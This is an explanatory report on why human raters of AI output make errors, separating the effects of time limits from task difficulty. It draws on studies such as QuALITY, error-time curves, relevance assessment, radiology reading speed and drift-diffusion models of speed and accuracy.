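# Time limits and task difficulty as causes of human rater error

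## What counts as a rater error, and what can cause one

A rater is a person who judges whether an answer, an argument or a critique is correct or good. Companies that build AI systems employ thousands of raters because no automatic test can determine whether much of the systems' output is right, including legal briefs, summaries of novels and medical advice. Raters may make mistakes because they have too little time or because the task is too hard for them. More time helps a rater who was hurrying, but it may not help one who lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong. To tell these causes apart, experimenters need a definition of error that lets them count mistakes, and they need to change one cause at a time.

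### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

Much of this work falls to contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, hired 30,000 of them in 2025. They use detailed rubrics to grade AI systems on small professional tasks, such as writing a financial memo. By August 2026 the company was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 contracted AI workers.

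Many of these ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that raters prefer. A rater typically sees two responses and picks the better one. As *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the company then uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores outputs in the raters' place and can score far more of them than people could read. A rating error can therefore affect much more than the item being rated. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will give such answers high scores, and training will make the first model produce more of them.

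Ratings also produce the benchmark scores people use to compare AI systems. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and raters compare each result with a human professional's work for the same brief. An agent's score is the share of its projects that pass, so every mistaken approval raises it.

Finally, raters take part in research on scalable oversight, which develops methods for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they could not reliably check unaided. One such method is debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a less informed judge. In this research, the system may have more information than the rater from the start.

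### Counting errors against a gold label

To score a rater, an experimenter needs a gold label, which is the answer treated as correct. It may come from an exam's answer key, a program that runs the code being judged, or experts who had more time. The error rate is the share of a rater's judgements that disagree with the gold label. If the label is wrong, a correct judgement is counted as an error.

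Errors go in two directions. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve as correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Suppose that a rater checks 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong:

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Rater rejects | 6 | 26 | 32 |
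| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The rater made 14 + 6 = 20 errors, an error rate of 20%. The false positive rate is 14/40 = 35% and the false negative rate is 6/60 = 10%. If the same rater judged a batch of 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones at the same rates, they would approve 7 wrong answers and reject 8 correct ones. The error rate would drop to 15% even though the rater had not improved. An error rate depends partly on the mix of items, which is a reason to report the false positive and false negative rates separately.

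The rate at which a rater passes bad work can differ widely from the rate at which the same rater fails good work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human labels on tasks that AI agents had attempted. A language model judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that humans had failed, but failed only 1.8% of those that humans had passed. Human experts can also miss errors more often than they flag correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors, missing more than half, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

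Those two figures depend on the cut-off the experimenter chooses. The experts in *EduPanel* gave each output an agreement score, and a score of 2 or lower counted as a flag. A higher cut-off would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms. The chance that a planted error receives a lower score than a correct output can be measured without a cut-off. It was 77% in that study, compared with 50% for random scoring. The trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms also complicates any study of time limits. A hurried rater may start to approve whatever looks plausible, or to reject whatever looks doubtful, and either shift changes the false positive rate even if the rater can still tell good from bad equally well.

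### Correcting for guesses

Many experiments ask raters to choose among fixed options instead of approving or rejecting. A rater who guesses at random will be right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, so raw accuracies can't be compared directly when the number of options differs. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, notes that a score of 0.5 indicates real ability when chance is 1/4 but not when it is 1/2.

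The usual correction starts from a simple model of the rater. Let c be the number of options and k the share of questions to which the rater knows the answer. On the rest, a share of 1 − k, the rater guesses at random and is right once in c times. Accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/c,

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/c)/(1 − 1/c).

A rater who scores 70% on two-option questions has k = (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. One who scores 48% on four-option questions has k = (0.48 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.31. The correction reduces the gap between them from 22 percentage points to 9, and a rater would need 55% on four-option questions to match 70% on two-option questions. Examiners in educational testing have long used an equivalent formula, which subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of options. If no question is skipped, dividing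 that score by the number of questions gives k. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the same correction to AI models because its questions about the arts vary in their number of options.

The weak point is the assumption that raters either know the answer or guess blindly. Frederic Lord, a founder of modern test theory, called it "usually totally implausible" (Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*). Frary's 1988 teaching module, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives an example. Someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. Their corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, so k is about 0.11 even though they knew no answer outright. A rater convinced by persuasive wrong answers will do worse than chance, which makes k negative. For example,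 a rater who gets 40% of two-option questions right has a k of −0.20.

The correction matters little for comparisons within one format, since it only rescales the scores. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated five-option exams and found that raw and corrected scoring passed and failed the same candidates, as long as the pass mark was rescaled too. For comparisons across formats, k is useful, but only as a rough conversion. A rater who can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, gets 50% and a k of 0.33. If the same rater sees only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, k falls to zero, even though the rater knows just as much.

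The formula also does not suit approve-or-reject judgements, because the two verdicts may not be equally common. A rater who approved all 100 answers in the table above would be right on 60 of them and get k = 0.20 without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The rater's false positive rate of 100% would reveal this.

### Too little time, or too hard a task

Both suspected causes, short time limits and difficult tasks, occur in commercial rating. Contract workers who rated Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A complaint in December 2024 concerned expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google had reportedly told its contractor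 GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip prompts requiring specialised knowledge, and should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note. Earlier guidelines had told raters to skip tasks if they lacked the necessary skills, such as coding or mathematics. It is hard to say how common such conditions are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the evidence on strain and high daily volumes comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence about people who rank responses for RLHF is limited.

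Records from ordinary rating work seldom show whether the time limit or the difficulty of the task caused an error. If raters have five minutes per item and err on 10% of everyday questions and 30% of questions about tax law, the tax questions could be too hard for them even with more time, or they could have answered well with fifteen minutes to look up the rules.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of time by giving the same items to raters from one pool and randomly assigning each rater a limit of five or fifteen minutes, so that the two groups differ on average only in their limit. If the error rate on the tax questions is 30% with five minutes and 12% with fifteen, lack of time caused most of the errors in the five-minute group. If the rate is still 29% with fifteen minutes, the extra time made almost no difference, and something else caused the errors.

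The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate than the effect of a time limit, because harder items usually take longer to rate. If the limit stays at five minutes while the items get harder, time pressure rises too. The experimenter has to either set a limit so generous that hardly anyone reaches it or test several limits at each level of difficulty. The *Remote Labor Index* faces this problem in practice. It asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes per project, and it expects the time needed to grow as AI work becomes more complex. With an unchanged limit, more complex work would leave raters shorter of time and, quite possibly, less able to judge the work even if they had enough time. The score alone could not separate the two effects.

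How hard an item is to rate also depends on the rater. In item-response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, the chance of a right answer depends on both the item's difficulty and the person's ability. An item may be hard because it is long, because right and wrong answers look alike, or because it requires specialist knowledge. A tax lawyer rating a tax question would face only some of these obstacles. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) names inattention, fatigue, poor task design and ambiguous instructions as other sources of faulty labels. An experiment on time limits must also keep these equal across its groups.

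### When a rater who differs is not wrong

Counting every departure from the gold label as an error, as this report has done so far, is too harsh for many ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses "error" only for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and not for variation that arises because a task is ambiguous or a matter of taste. The paper cites an analysis of two collections of preference ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

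Agreement statistics cannot distinguish rater errors from differences in taste. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's annotators agreed with one another only 63% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and raters erred independently, two raters who were each correct about 75% of the time would agree at that rate. Raters who made no errors but had somewhat different tastes could also agree at that rate.

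One way to separate errors from legitimate disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Weeks later they reviewed their own and their colleagues' explanations and said whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer stood by any of their reasons for it. The other labels counted as valid, even when they conflicted. The procedure is time-consuming, as each annotator needed about 26 hours to label 500 items and another 15 to review them.

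The opposite mistake is to treat every odd rating as a sincere view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no opinion on the question and answer because they were asked to. In the study, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Whether a rating can be wrong depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A rater who supplies evidence can be mistaken about the fact, and one who stands in for the designers can misjudge what they would have said. When raters have the authority to decide, voting with the minority is not an error. The effects of time and difficulty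 on error are therefore easiest to study on factual questions, where a gold label has a clear meaning.

Some questions have a right answer that nobody can yet supply. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, as when people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what makes it one. But on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of the next AI model, even expert consensus is a poor gold label. Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light was carried by a medium called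 the luminiferous aether, and a rater who doubted this would have scored badly against their consensus.

No one can compute an error rate for such tasks, though errors surely occur. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. For research, they propose substitute tasks with known answers. One is a task that a domain expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's verdict as the gold label, as in sandwiching experiments. Another is a finished research problem whose solution appeared too late to enter the AI system's training data. Both substitutes have a gold label because somebody has already answered the question, and it remains a guess that raters fail in the same way on questions nobody has answered.

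## What happens to accuracy when the time is cut

### Forty-five seconds for a question about a long text

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about short stories and magazine articles, collected to test how well AI models understand long texts. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). To find out which questions required reading the passage carefully, the researchers had people answer them with limited time.

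Five raters answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before revealing the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer after the passage disappeared. Failing to choose counted as an error. Raters from the same pool of 45 crowd workers also answered the questions with no time limit, reading each passage in full before answering all 20 questions about it.

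Without a time limit, individual raters agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. With 45 seconds, raters chose the right answer 48.2% of the time. After correcting for guessing among four options, k is 0.88 without the limit and 0.31 with it.

Carelessness does not explain the low timed score. The researchers mixed in check questions that a rater could answer in the time, for example by searching for a quotation to see who said it, and raters got 83.8% of those right. Timed accuracy also rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because raters found better ways to search with practice. Removing weaker raters along the way may explain part of the gain, but the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried raters missed, which should have pushed accuracy down.

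The 91.2% slightly overstates the untimed raters' accuracy. Their votes, together with the question writer's answer, decided the gold label, so a rater who voted with the majority helped make that answer correct. The researchers also dropped raters who scored below 75% in a round. The timed and untimed conditions differed in how questions were grouped as well as in time. Untimed raters spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions, which is at most three minutes per question, but they read the passage once and used that reading for all 20. Timed raters got each question from a different passage.

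Pang and colleagues labelled a question hard if most of its five timed raters got it wrong. These questions form QuALITY-HARD, which makes up 49.9% of the dataset. Because the subset was selected for timed raters' errors, their low accuracy on it is not a finding. Chance also affected which questions were labelled hard. If timed raters had the same 48.2% chance of answering each question correctly, about 53% of the questions would still have been labelled hard.

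Three new raters answered each question without a time limit, and their answers played no part in setting the gold label. On a sample of 367 questions, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time on the hard half and 97.0% on the easy half. A majority of three usually does better than one rater, but the result still shows that people who read the passage could answer most of the questions that hurried raters had got wrong, so lack of time had caused most of the errors. The hard questions were still somewhat harder than the easy ones without a time limit.

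That gap might have been wider if the researchers had kept every question. They discarded 883 of the original 7,620 because the untimed raters reached no majority or found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. This made the gold labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removed some questions that people get wrong no matter how much time they have.

### From two points to a curve

QuALITY compares only two conditions, 45 seconds and no limit, although researchers preparing a debate experiment later tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds. With several limits, an experimenter can draw a speed–accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the time allowed for the same kind of item and rater. Cognitive psychologists often describe such curves with an equation of this form:

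a(t) = g + (m − g)(1 − e^(−(t − s)/r)) for t > s.

Here a(t) is accuracy with a limit of t seconds, and g is the accuracy of guessing. For the first s seconds, the rater has found nothing useful and can only guess. Accuracy then climbs towards m, the accuracy ceiling for a given rater on that kind of item, no matter how much time is allowed. The smaller r is, the faster accuracy climbs.

With the invented values g = 0.25, m = 0.90, s = 20 and r = 50, accuracy is 51% at 45 seconds, 74% at 90, 87% at 180 and 90% at 360. The first doubling of the time adds 23 percentage points and the last adds 3. A rater who lacks the knowledge to judge the item might have a ceiling (m) of 0.50 instead of 0.90.

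Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, used curves of this kind to measure how much effort a task takes. They chose ten common crowdsourcing tasks, such as tagging an image, adding numbers and finding a spelling mistake. Workers did each task under seven time limits and with no limit, in random order, and the answer box stopped working when the time ran out. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the error rates, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, and took the area under it:

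ETA = ∫₀^∞ e(t) dt,

where e(t) is the rescaled error rate at limit t and ETA stands for error-time area. If workers always failed with less than 3 seconds and always succeeded with more, the area would be 3 seconds. Cheng and colleagues found that the measure closely tracked how workers ranked the ten tasks by effort.

The curves also show that people can take much longer than they need. Workers without a limit took 10.9 seconds on average to find a spelling mistake, but the fitted error rate had already fallen to 10% at a limit of 5.5 seconds. Workers needed more time to reach the same error rate on harder versions of a task. To reach a 10% error rate when labeling an image, they needed 2.3 seconds with two labels to choose from and 5.0 seconds with sixteen.

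The measure cannot by itself distinguish lack of time from lack of ability, because the rescaling removes the error that remains at long limits. As Cheng and colleagues note, a task that people find difficult at every limit gets a small area, just like a task they can do almost instantly. Separating the two causes requires looking at the height of the curve as well as the area.

### Labelling images in a tenth of a second

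For simple pictures, accuracy falls most steeply when the time is cut below one second. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) chose a speed at which raters were bound to make mistakes, then used statistics to correct the errors.

The raters watched a stream of 100 images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. By the time they reacted, several more images had gone by. In a calibration test, 1,000 workers pressed the key an average of 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. Each press could therefore have been a response to any of several recent images. Because every rater saw the images in a different order, the images around the dog varied, and a program could combine several raters' presses to work out which image they had all reacted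 to.

The researchers compared five raters at this speed with three who worked at their own pace, taking 1.7 seconds per image on average:

| Raters looked for | Targets missed, own pace | Targets missed, 0.1 s | Wrong images among those labelled, own pace | Wrong images among those labelled, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
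| People eating breakfast | 11% | 26% | 7% | 10% |

Raters who were rushed mostly erred by missing targets, and they missed more when the concept was harder to recognise. The researchers could partly control the balance between misses and false alarms by setting how much evidence the program required before labelling an image. With ten raters per image, the share of targets missed fell to 4%, the same as when raters worked at their own pace, and the work still took only a fifth of the total labour.

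Pooling helps less when raters all overlook the same thing, and Krishna and colleagues found signs of this. Of the missed images, 72% were untypical examples of their class, such as rare breeds of dog. When raters had to react to images without a dog, they caught only 31% of them at a tenth of a second per image, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second to reach 90%. A rater can notice a dog at once but has to scan the whole picture to rule one out. Approving an AI system's answer is arguably closer to ruling out a dog, because the rater has to be satisfied that the whole answer is free of mistakes.

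### Judging whether a document is relevant

Search engine experiments are closer to ordinary rating work. A person reads a document and decides whether it is relevant to a query, and the researcher compares that decision with an expert's.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (Rahbariasl and Smucker, 2019) reports an experiment in which 48 people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 documents, half of which were relevant. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document, after which the text disappeared and they had to decide. Accuracy was 70% at 15 seconds, 70% at 30 and 72% at 60, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. With the 60-second limit, participants took 17 seconds on average and overran on only 2% of documents, so the limit hardly mattered to most of them.

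Accuracy stayed nearly level as the time was cut, but the kind of error changed. The false positive rate, here the share of irrelevant documents that participants accepted, was 30% at 15 seconds, 26% at 30 and 23% at 60, a trend far too strong to be chance. Hurried participants also accepted slightly more of the relevant documents, 68% against 64%, which partly offset the extra false positives. Because there were equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, overall accuracy barely changed. If only one document in ten had been relevant, the same rates would have given an accuracy of about 70% at 15 seconds and 76% at 60.

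*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that limiting the time could make judgements better. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full. Crowd workers in the United States and India rated documents on a four-level scale, and the researchers measured agreement with expert labels using Cohen's kappa. Like k, kappa corrects for chance, so it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

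With no time limit, the combined verdicts of five American workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.50. On the same documents, kappa was 0.49 with a 15-second limit and 0.47 with a 30-second limit. For Indian workers, it was 0.47 with no limit, 0.50 at 15 seconds and 0.48 at 30. A simple time limit therefore made little difference on this scale, although 15 seconds did somewhat better than no limit against a second set of expert labels, which only marked documents as relevant or not.

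The larger gain came from the last experiment, in which American workers with 30 seconds per document reached a kappa of 0.61. But these workers had to spend the full 30 seconds on each document, so some of the improvement may have come from making people look for longer. The 0.61 is also the highest of ten values that fluctuate: 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5. Indian workers did best at 25 seconds, with 0.53.

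Agreement among the Americans fell to 0.48 at 50 seconds, but the number of workers per document had also fallen, so this doesn't show that longer viewing made each worker less accurate. The researchers had fixed the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, which allowed 25 workers at 6 seconds each but only three at 50. When they used three workers at every display time, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off, perhaps declining slightly. Maddalena concludes that 25 to 30 seconds per document is best for someone with a fixed budget.

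### Radiologists at twice their usual speed

Experts also make more errors when they have to hurry. In a pilot study published in 2015, five radiologists at a teaching hospital read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The researchers measured each radiologist's normal reporting time, then randomly assigned each one 12 scans to read at that pace and 12 of similar complexity to read twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

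The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but its size is very uncertain. If the 120 readings are independent, the true increase could plausibly be from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Muroff and Berlin, who reviewed this literature, warned against generalising from studies with so few radiologists and scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* The experiment also tested only one faster speed, so it can't show whether a 20% cut in time would do any harm.

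A retrospective study seems to suggest that faster reporting does not increase errors. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 27 CT reports with discrepancies had taken an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 minutes for control reports. But the radiologists set their own pace and may have slowed down for harder scans, so their reporting times cannot show what would have happened if they had been given less time.

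### People judging what AI systems produce

In the largest recent experiment with varied time limits, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked visitors to a public website whether images were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five images, the site showed each one for a randomly chosen 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as the visitor wanted. The researchers knew the correct label for each image because they had either generated it or traced the photograph to its source.

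Accuracy on real photographs stopped rising by 5 seconds of viewing time. On AI-generated images it kept rising for longer, reaching 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20. This makes sense because a generated image may contain a telltale flaw that takes time to find, such as a badly drawn hand, while a real photograph contains no equally conclusive evidence that it is real.

Most viewers misjudged some images however long they looked. At 1 second, viewers did worse than chance on 43% of the AI-generated images. The share fell to 30% at 5 seconds, 25% at 10 and 17% at 20, and stayed at 17% with no time limit. The researchers had picked the most convincing images from 2024 generators, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's images. The pattern is more informative, with extra time improving many judgements and then ceasing to help while most people still got a sizeable group of images wrong.

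When raters have help from an AI system, the effect of extra time may depend on when they get that help. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people documents of uneven reliability and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model only at the start, only near the end, throughout, or not at all.

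With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The extra 20 minutes helped those who began alone a great deal and the others hardly at all. With 30 minutes, those with early access also remembered less of the documents, so they may have absorbed less of the evidence they were supposed to weigh. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, so asking raters whether they had enough time might not reveal the problem. However, the task was to write an essay, and the results could differ for simpler verdicts.

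*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment that did find a benefit from extra time. Participants saw AI risk predictions at the start of a task, and they were more likely to move far enough away from incorrect predictions when they had longer to decide. They started with a prediction they could revise, whereas Zhi and colleagues' participants had to build an argument from several documents, and the model could do much of that work for them.

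A time limit does not always put participants under pressure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Each round had a 60-second limit, which participants reached in 68 of 60,320 rounds (about 0.1%). Results from such an experiment are effectively results without a time limit.

### Where the curve is steep and where it is flat

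Cutting the time reduces accuracy most when it keeps raters from reaching the evidence. Untimed QuALITY raters said that at least a long paragraph or two of the passage was necessary for 81% of the hard questions and 74% of the easy ones. Someone with 45 seconds first has to find those paragraphs among thousands of words, so small changes in time around that limit have a large effect on accuracy. Rahbariasl and Smucker's participants had even less time but lost almost no accuracy. They were about as accurate with short excerpts as with full documents (72% against 70%), which suggests that they could usually find what they needed quickly.

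Once raters have had time to reach the evidence, their accuracy can stop improving well short of 100%. Rahbariasl and Smucker's participants were right 85% of the time on documents about railway accidents, with either a 15-second or a 60-second limit. On documents about radio waves and brain cancer, they were right 68% of the time at 15 seconds and 67% at 60, so the longer limit did not narrow the gap between the two topics.

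The equation above can't explain an improvement from a shorter limit, because in it accuracy never falls as time increases. The limit must be changing how people work. Maddalena suggests that unlimited time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. Making everyone look for exactly 30 seconds would also stop them from answering after a glance. These effects can help only if people have enough time for the task. When Maddalena's team cut the display to 3 seconds, most workers gave their verdict after the document had disappeared, and the Americans' agreement with the experts was 0.39, compared with 0.52 at 15 seconds.

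## Why time allowed and time taken give different answers

Annotation software can log how long a rater spends on each item, so data on time taken are far easier to collect than results from several time limits. Raters who are allowed more time tend to do better, as QuALITY's untimed readers did, but the judgements they spend longest on are often the ones they get wrong. This can happen because raters slow down for hard items and still get more of them wrong.

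### An example with easy and hard items

Suppose that raters judge 100 easy answers and 100 hard ones, spending either one minute or three minutes on each:

| | Judged in one minute | Judged in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy answers | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard answers | 12 of 20 right (60%) | 56 of 80 right (70%) |
| All answers | 84 of 100 right (84%) | 75 of 100 right (75%) |

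Raters were more accurate with three minutes than with one on both easy and hard answers. Across all answers combined, however, the three-minute judgements were 9 percentage points less accurate, and the correlation between time taken and being right was −0.11. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happened because raters spent three minutes mostly on hard answers.

Suppose also that the extra time caused the whole difference within each row. If an experimenter stopped everyone after one minute, raters would get 90% of the easy answers and 60% of the hard ones right, or 75% overall. If everyone spent three minutes, they would get 82.5% right overall. A manager who looked only at the logs might tell slow raters to hurry, and accuracy would fall.

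### Accuracy at a fixed deadline

The drift-diffusion model gives a more exact account of both patterns. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, trace it to statistical work of the 1940s on when to stop collecting data, which psychologists took up in the 1960s. In the model, a person choosing between two options gathers evidence that is noisy from moment to moment but leans, on average, towards one of them. After t seconds the total evidence is

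X(t) = vt + sB(t),

where v is the strength of the signal, s is the amount of noise (not the starting delay that s stood for in the earlier speed–accuracy equation), and B(t) is a continuous random walk with mean 0 and variance t. Positive values of X favour the right answer.

At a fixed deadline, the rater picks whichever answer the evidence favours. X(t) has a normal distribution with mean vt and standard deviation s√t, so the chance that it is positive is

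accuracy = Φ(v√t/s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. More time helps because the signal grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t. The gains shrink, though, since doubling v√t/s takes four times as long. With invented values of v/s, 0.3 for an easy item and 0.1 for a hard one, the formula gives:

| Deadline | Accuracy on the easy item | Accuracy on the hard item |
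|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 82% | 62% |
| 36 seconds | 96% | 73% |
| 100 seconds | 99.9% | 84% |

If v is positive, accuracy approaches 100% as the rater gets more time. If the rater can't tell which answer the evidence supports, v is zero and accuracy stays at 50% at every deadline. If the wrong answer looks better to the rater, v is negative and accuracy falls with time. When v/s is −0.1, for example, it falls from 38% at 9 seconds to 16% at 100 seconds, because the rater becomes surer of the wrong answer. Maximum accuracy on a batch of items can therefore be well below 100%. If v is positive for 80% of the items and zero for the rest, accuracy can't rise above 90%.

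In the model, useful evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start. That may be reasonable for an image or a short answer, but it fits long documents like those in QuALITY less well.

### When the rater decides when to stop

Most raters stop when they feel sure enough, not when the time runs out. The model represents this with a threshold, b. The rater keeps going until the evidence reaches b in favour of one answer or the other. If the threshold stays constant, then

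accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2vb/s²)),

average time taken = (b/v) tanh(vb/s²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as vb/s² grows. With s = 1 and the same two items as before, the results are:

| Threshold | Easy item: accuracy | Easy item: average time | Hard item: accuracy | Hard item: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 15 seconds | 73% | 23 seconds |
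| 10 | 99.8% | 33 seconds | 88% | 76 seconds |

At either threshold, the rater takes longer on the hard item and is less accurate on it. A rater who raises the threshold from 5 to 10 takes longer on both items and is more accurate on both. Longer times can therefore go with lower accuracy when they result from harder items, and with higher accuracy when they result from more careful raters.

The accuracy formula for a constant threshold does not contain t. If a rater with a threshold of 5 judges many items exactly as hard as the easy one, they are right 95% of the time, whether they take five seconds or a minute. The rater spends less time gathering evidence for a quick judgement, but they stop early only because the evidence happened to be strong. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel exactly when the threshold is constant. Slower judgements are less accurate if the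 threshold falls over time, and more accurate if it rises.

Mixing items of different difficulty makes slow judgements less accurate, on average, than fast ones. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, with the threshold still at 5. The formulas imply that 63% of the judgements made at five seconds are of easy items, and that 87% of all judgements made then are correct. At one minute, only 16% are of easy items, and 77% of all judgements are correct.

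A person whose net gain from a choice falls as they spend time on it has another reason to settle for less evidence the longer they think. In the version of the model that Fudenberg and colleagues study, someone chooses between two options without knowing how much better one is, and each second of thought reduces their net gain by the same amount. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably about equally good, so it makes sense to stop. The best threshold for how much evidence to require eventually shrinks towards zero. Over many choices, accuracy never rises with time taken, provided that the person's expectations about the mix of choices are correct. Yet the same person would have more information if they were made to decide later.

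Rating differs from this in that an error on a hard question counts as much as an error on an easy one, whereas choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal snacks does almost no harm. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on a case closer to rating, in which the person knows how bad a mistake would be but not how strong the signal is. The best threshold still shrinks to zero because the person comes to expect little from further evidence, but it shrinks more slowly. Raters who behave roughly like this would still make more errors in their slower judgements.

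The pattern can reverse when comparing different people. In the model, someone who loses more by taking extra time decides sooner and is usually less accurate, and never more so. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments with puzzles in which people who answered faster were more often wrong, which would follow if impulsive people found thinking more burdensome. Paying raters per item rather than per hour might have a similar effect, because they lose money by taking longer.

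*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) supports part of this account with evidence from outside the laboratory. It found that chess players moved faster under greater time pressure and more slowly when the decision was harder. Because time taken depends on both pressure and difficulty in such games, an analyst cannot tell from the time alone which was responsible.

### Opposite results for reading and problem solving

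Even among people doing the same task, those who take longer may do better or worse. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) analysed how 1,020 adults in Germany did in a field test for an international survey of adult skills, which had no overall time limit. One reading task was to search a list of preschool rules for the latest time children should arrive. One problem-solving task was to search a set of job websites and bookmark those that required neither registration nor a fee.

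The researchers estimated how the log-odds of a correct answer changed with the logarithm of the time taken, adjusting for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. The coefficient was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving, which means that people who took longer were less likely to be right on a typical reading task but more likely to be right on a typical problem.

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work is routine. Fluent readers recognise words and connect sentences without effort, so slow reading can be a sign of weak skill. Problem solving requires people to plan, check their progress and compare sources, and someone who rushes may skip a step. The problem-solving tasks were also much harder. An average person had about a 33% chance of solving an average one, compared with 65% for an average reading task.

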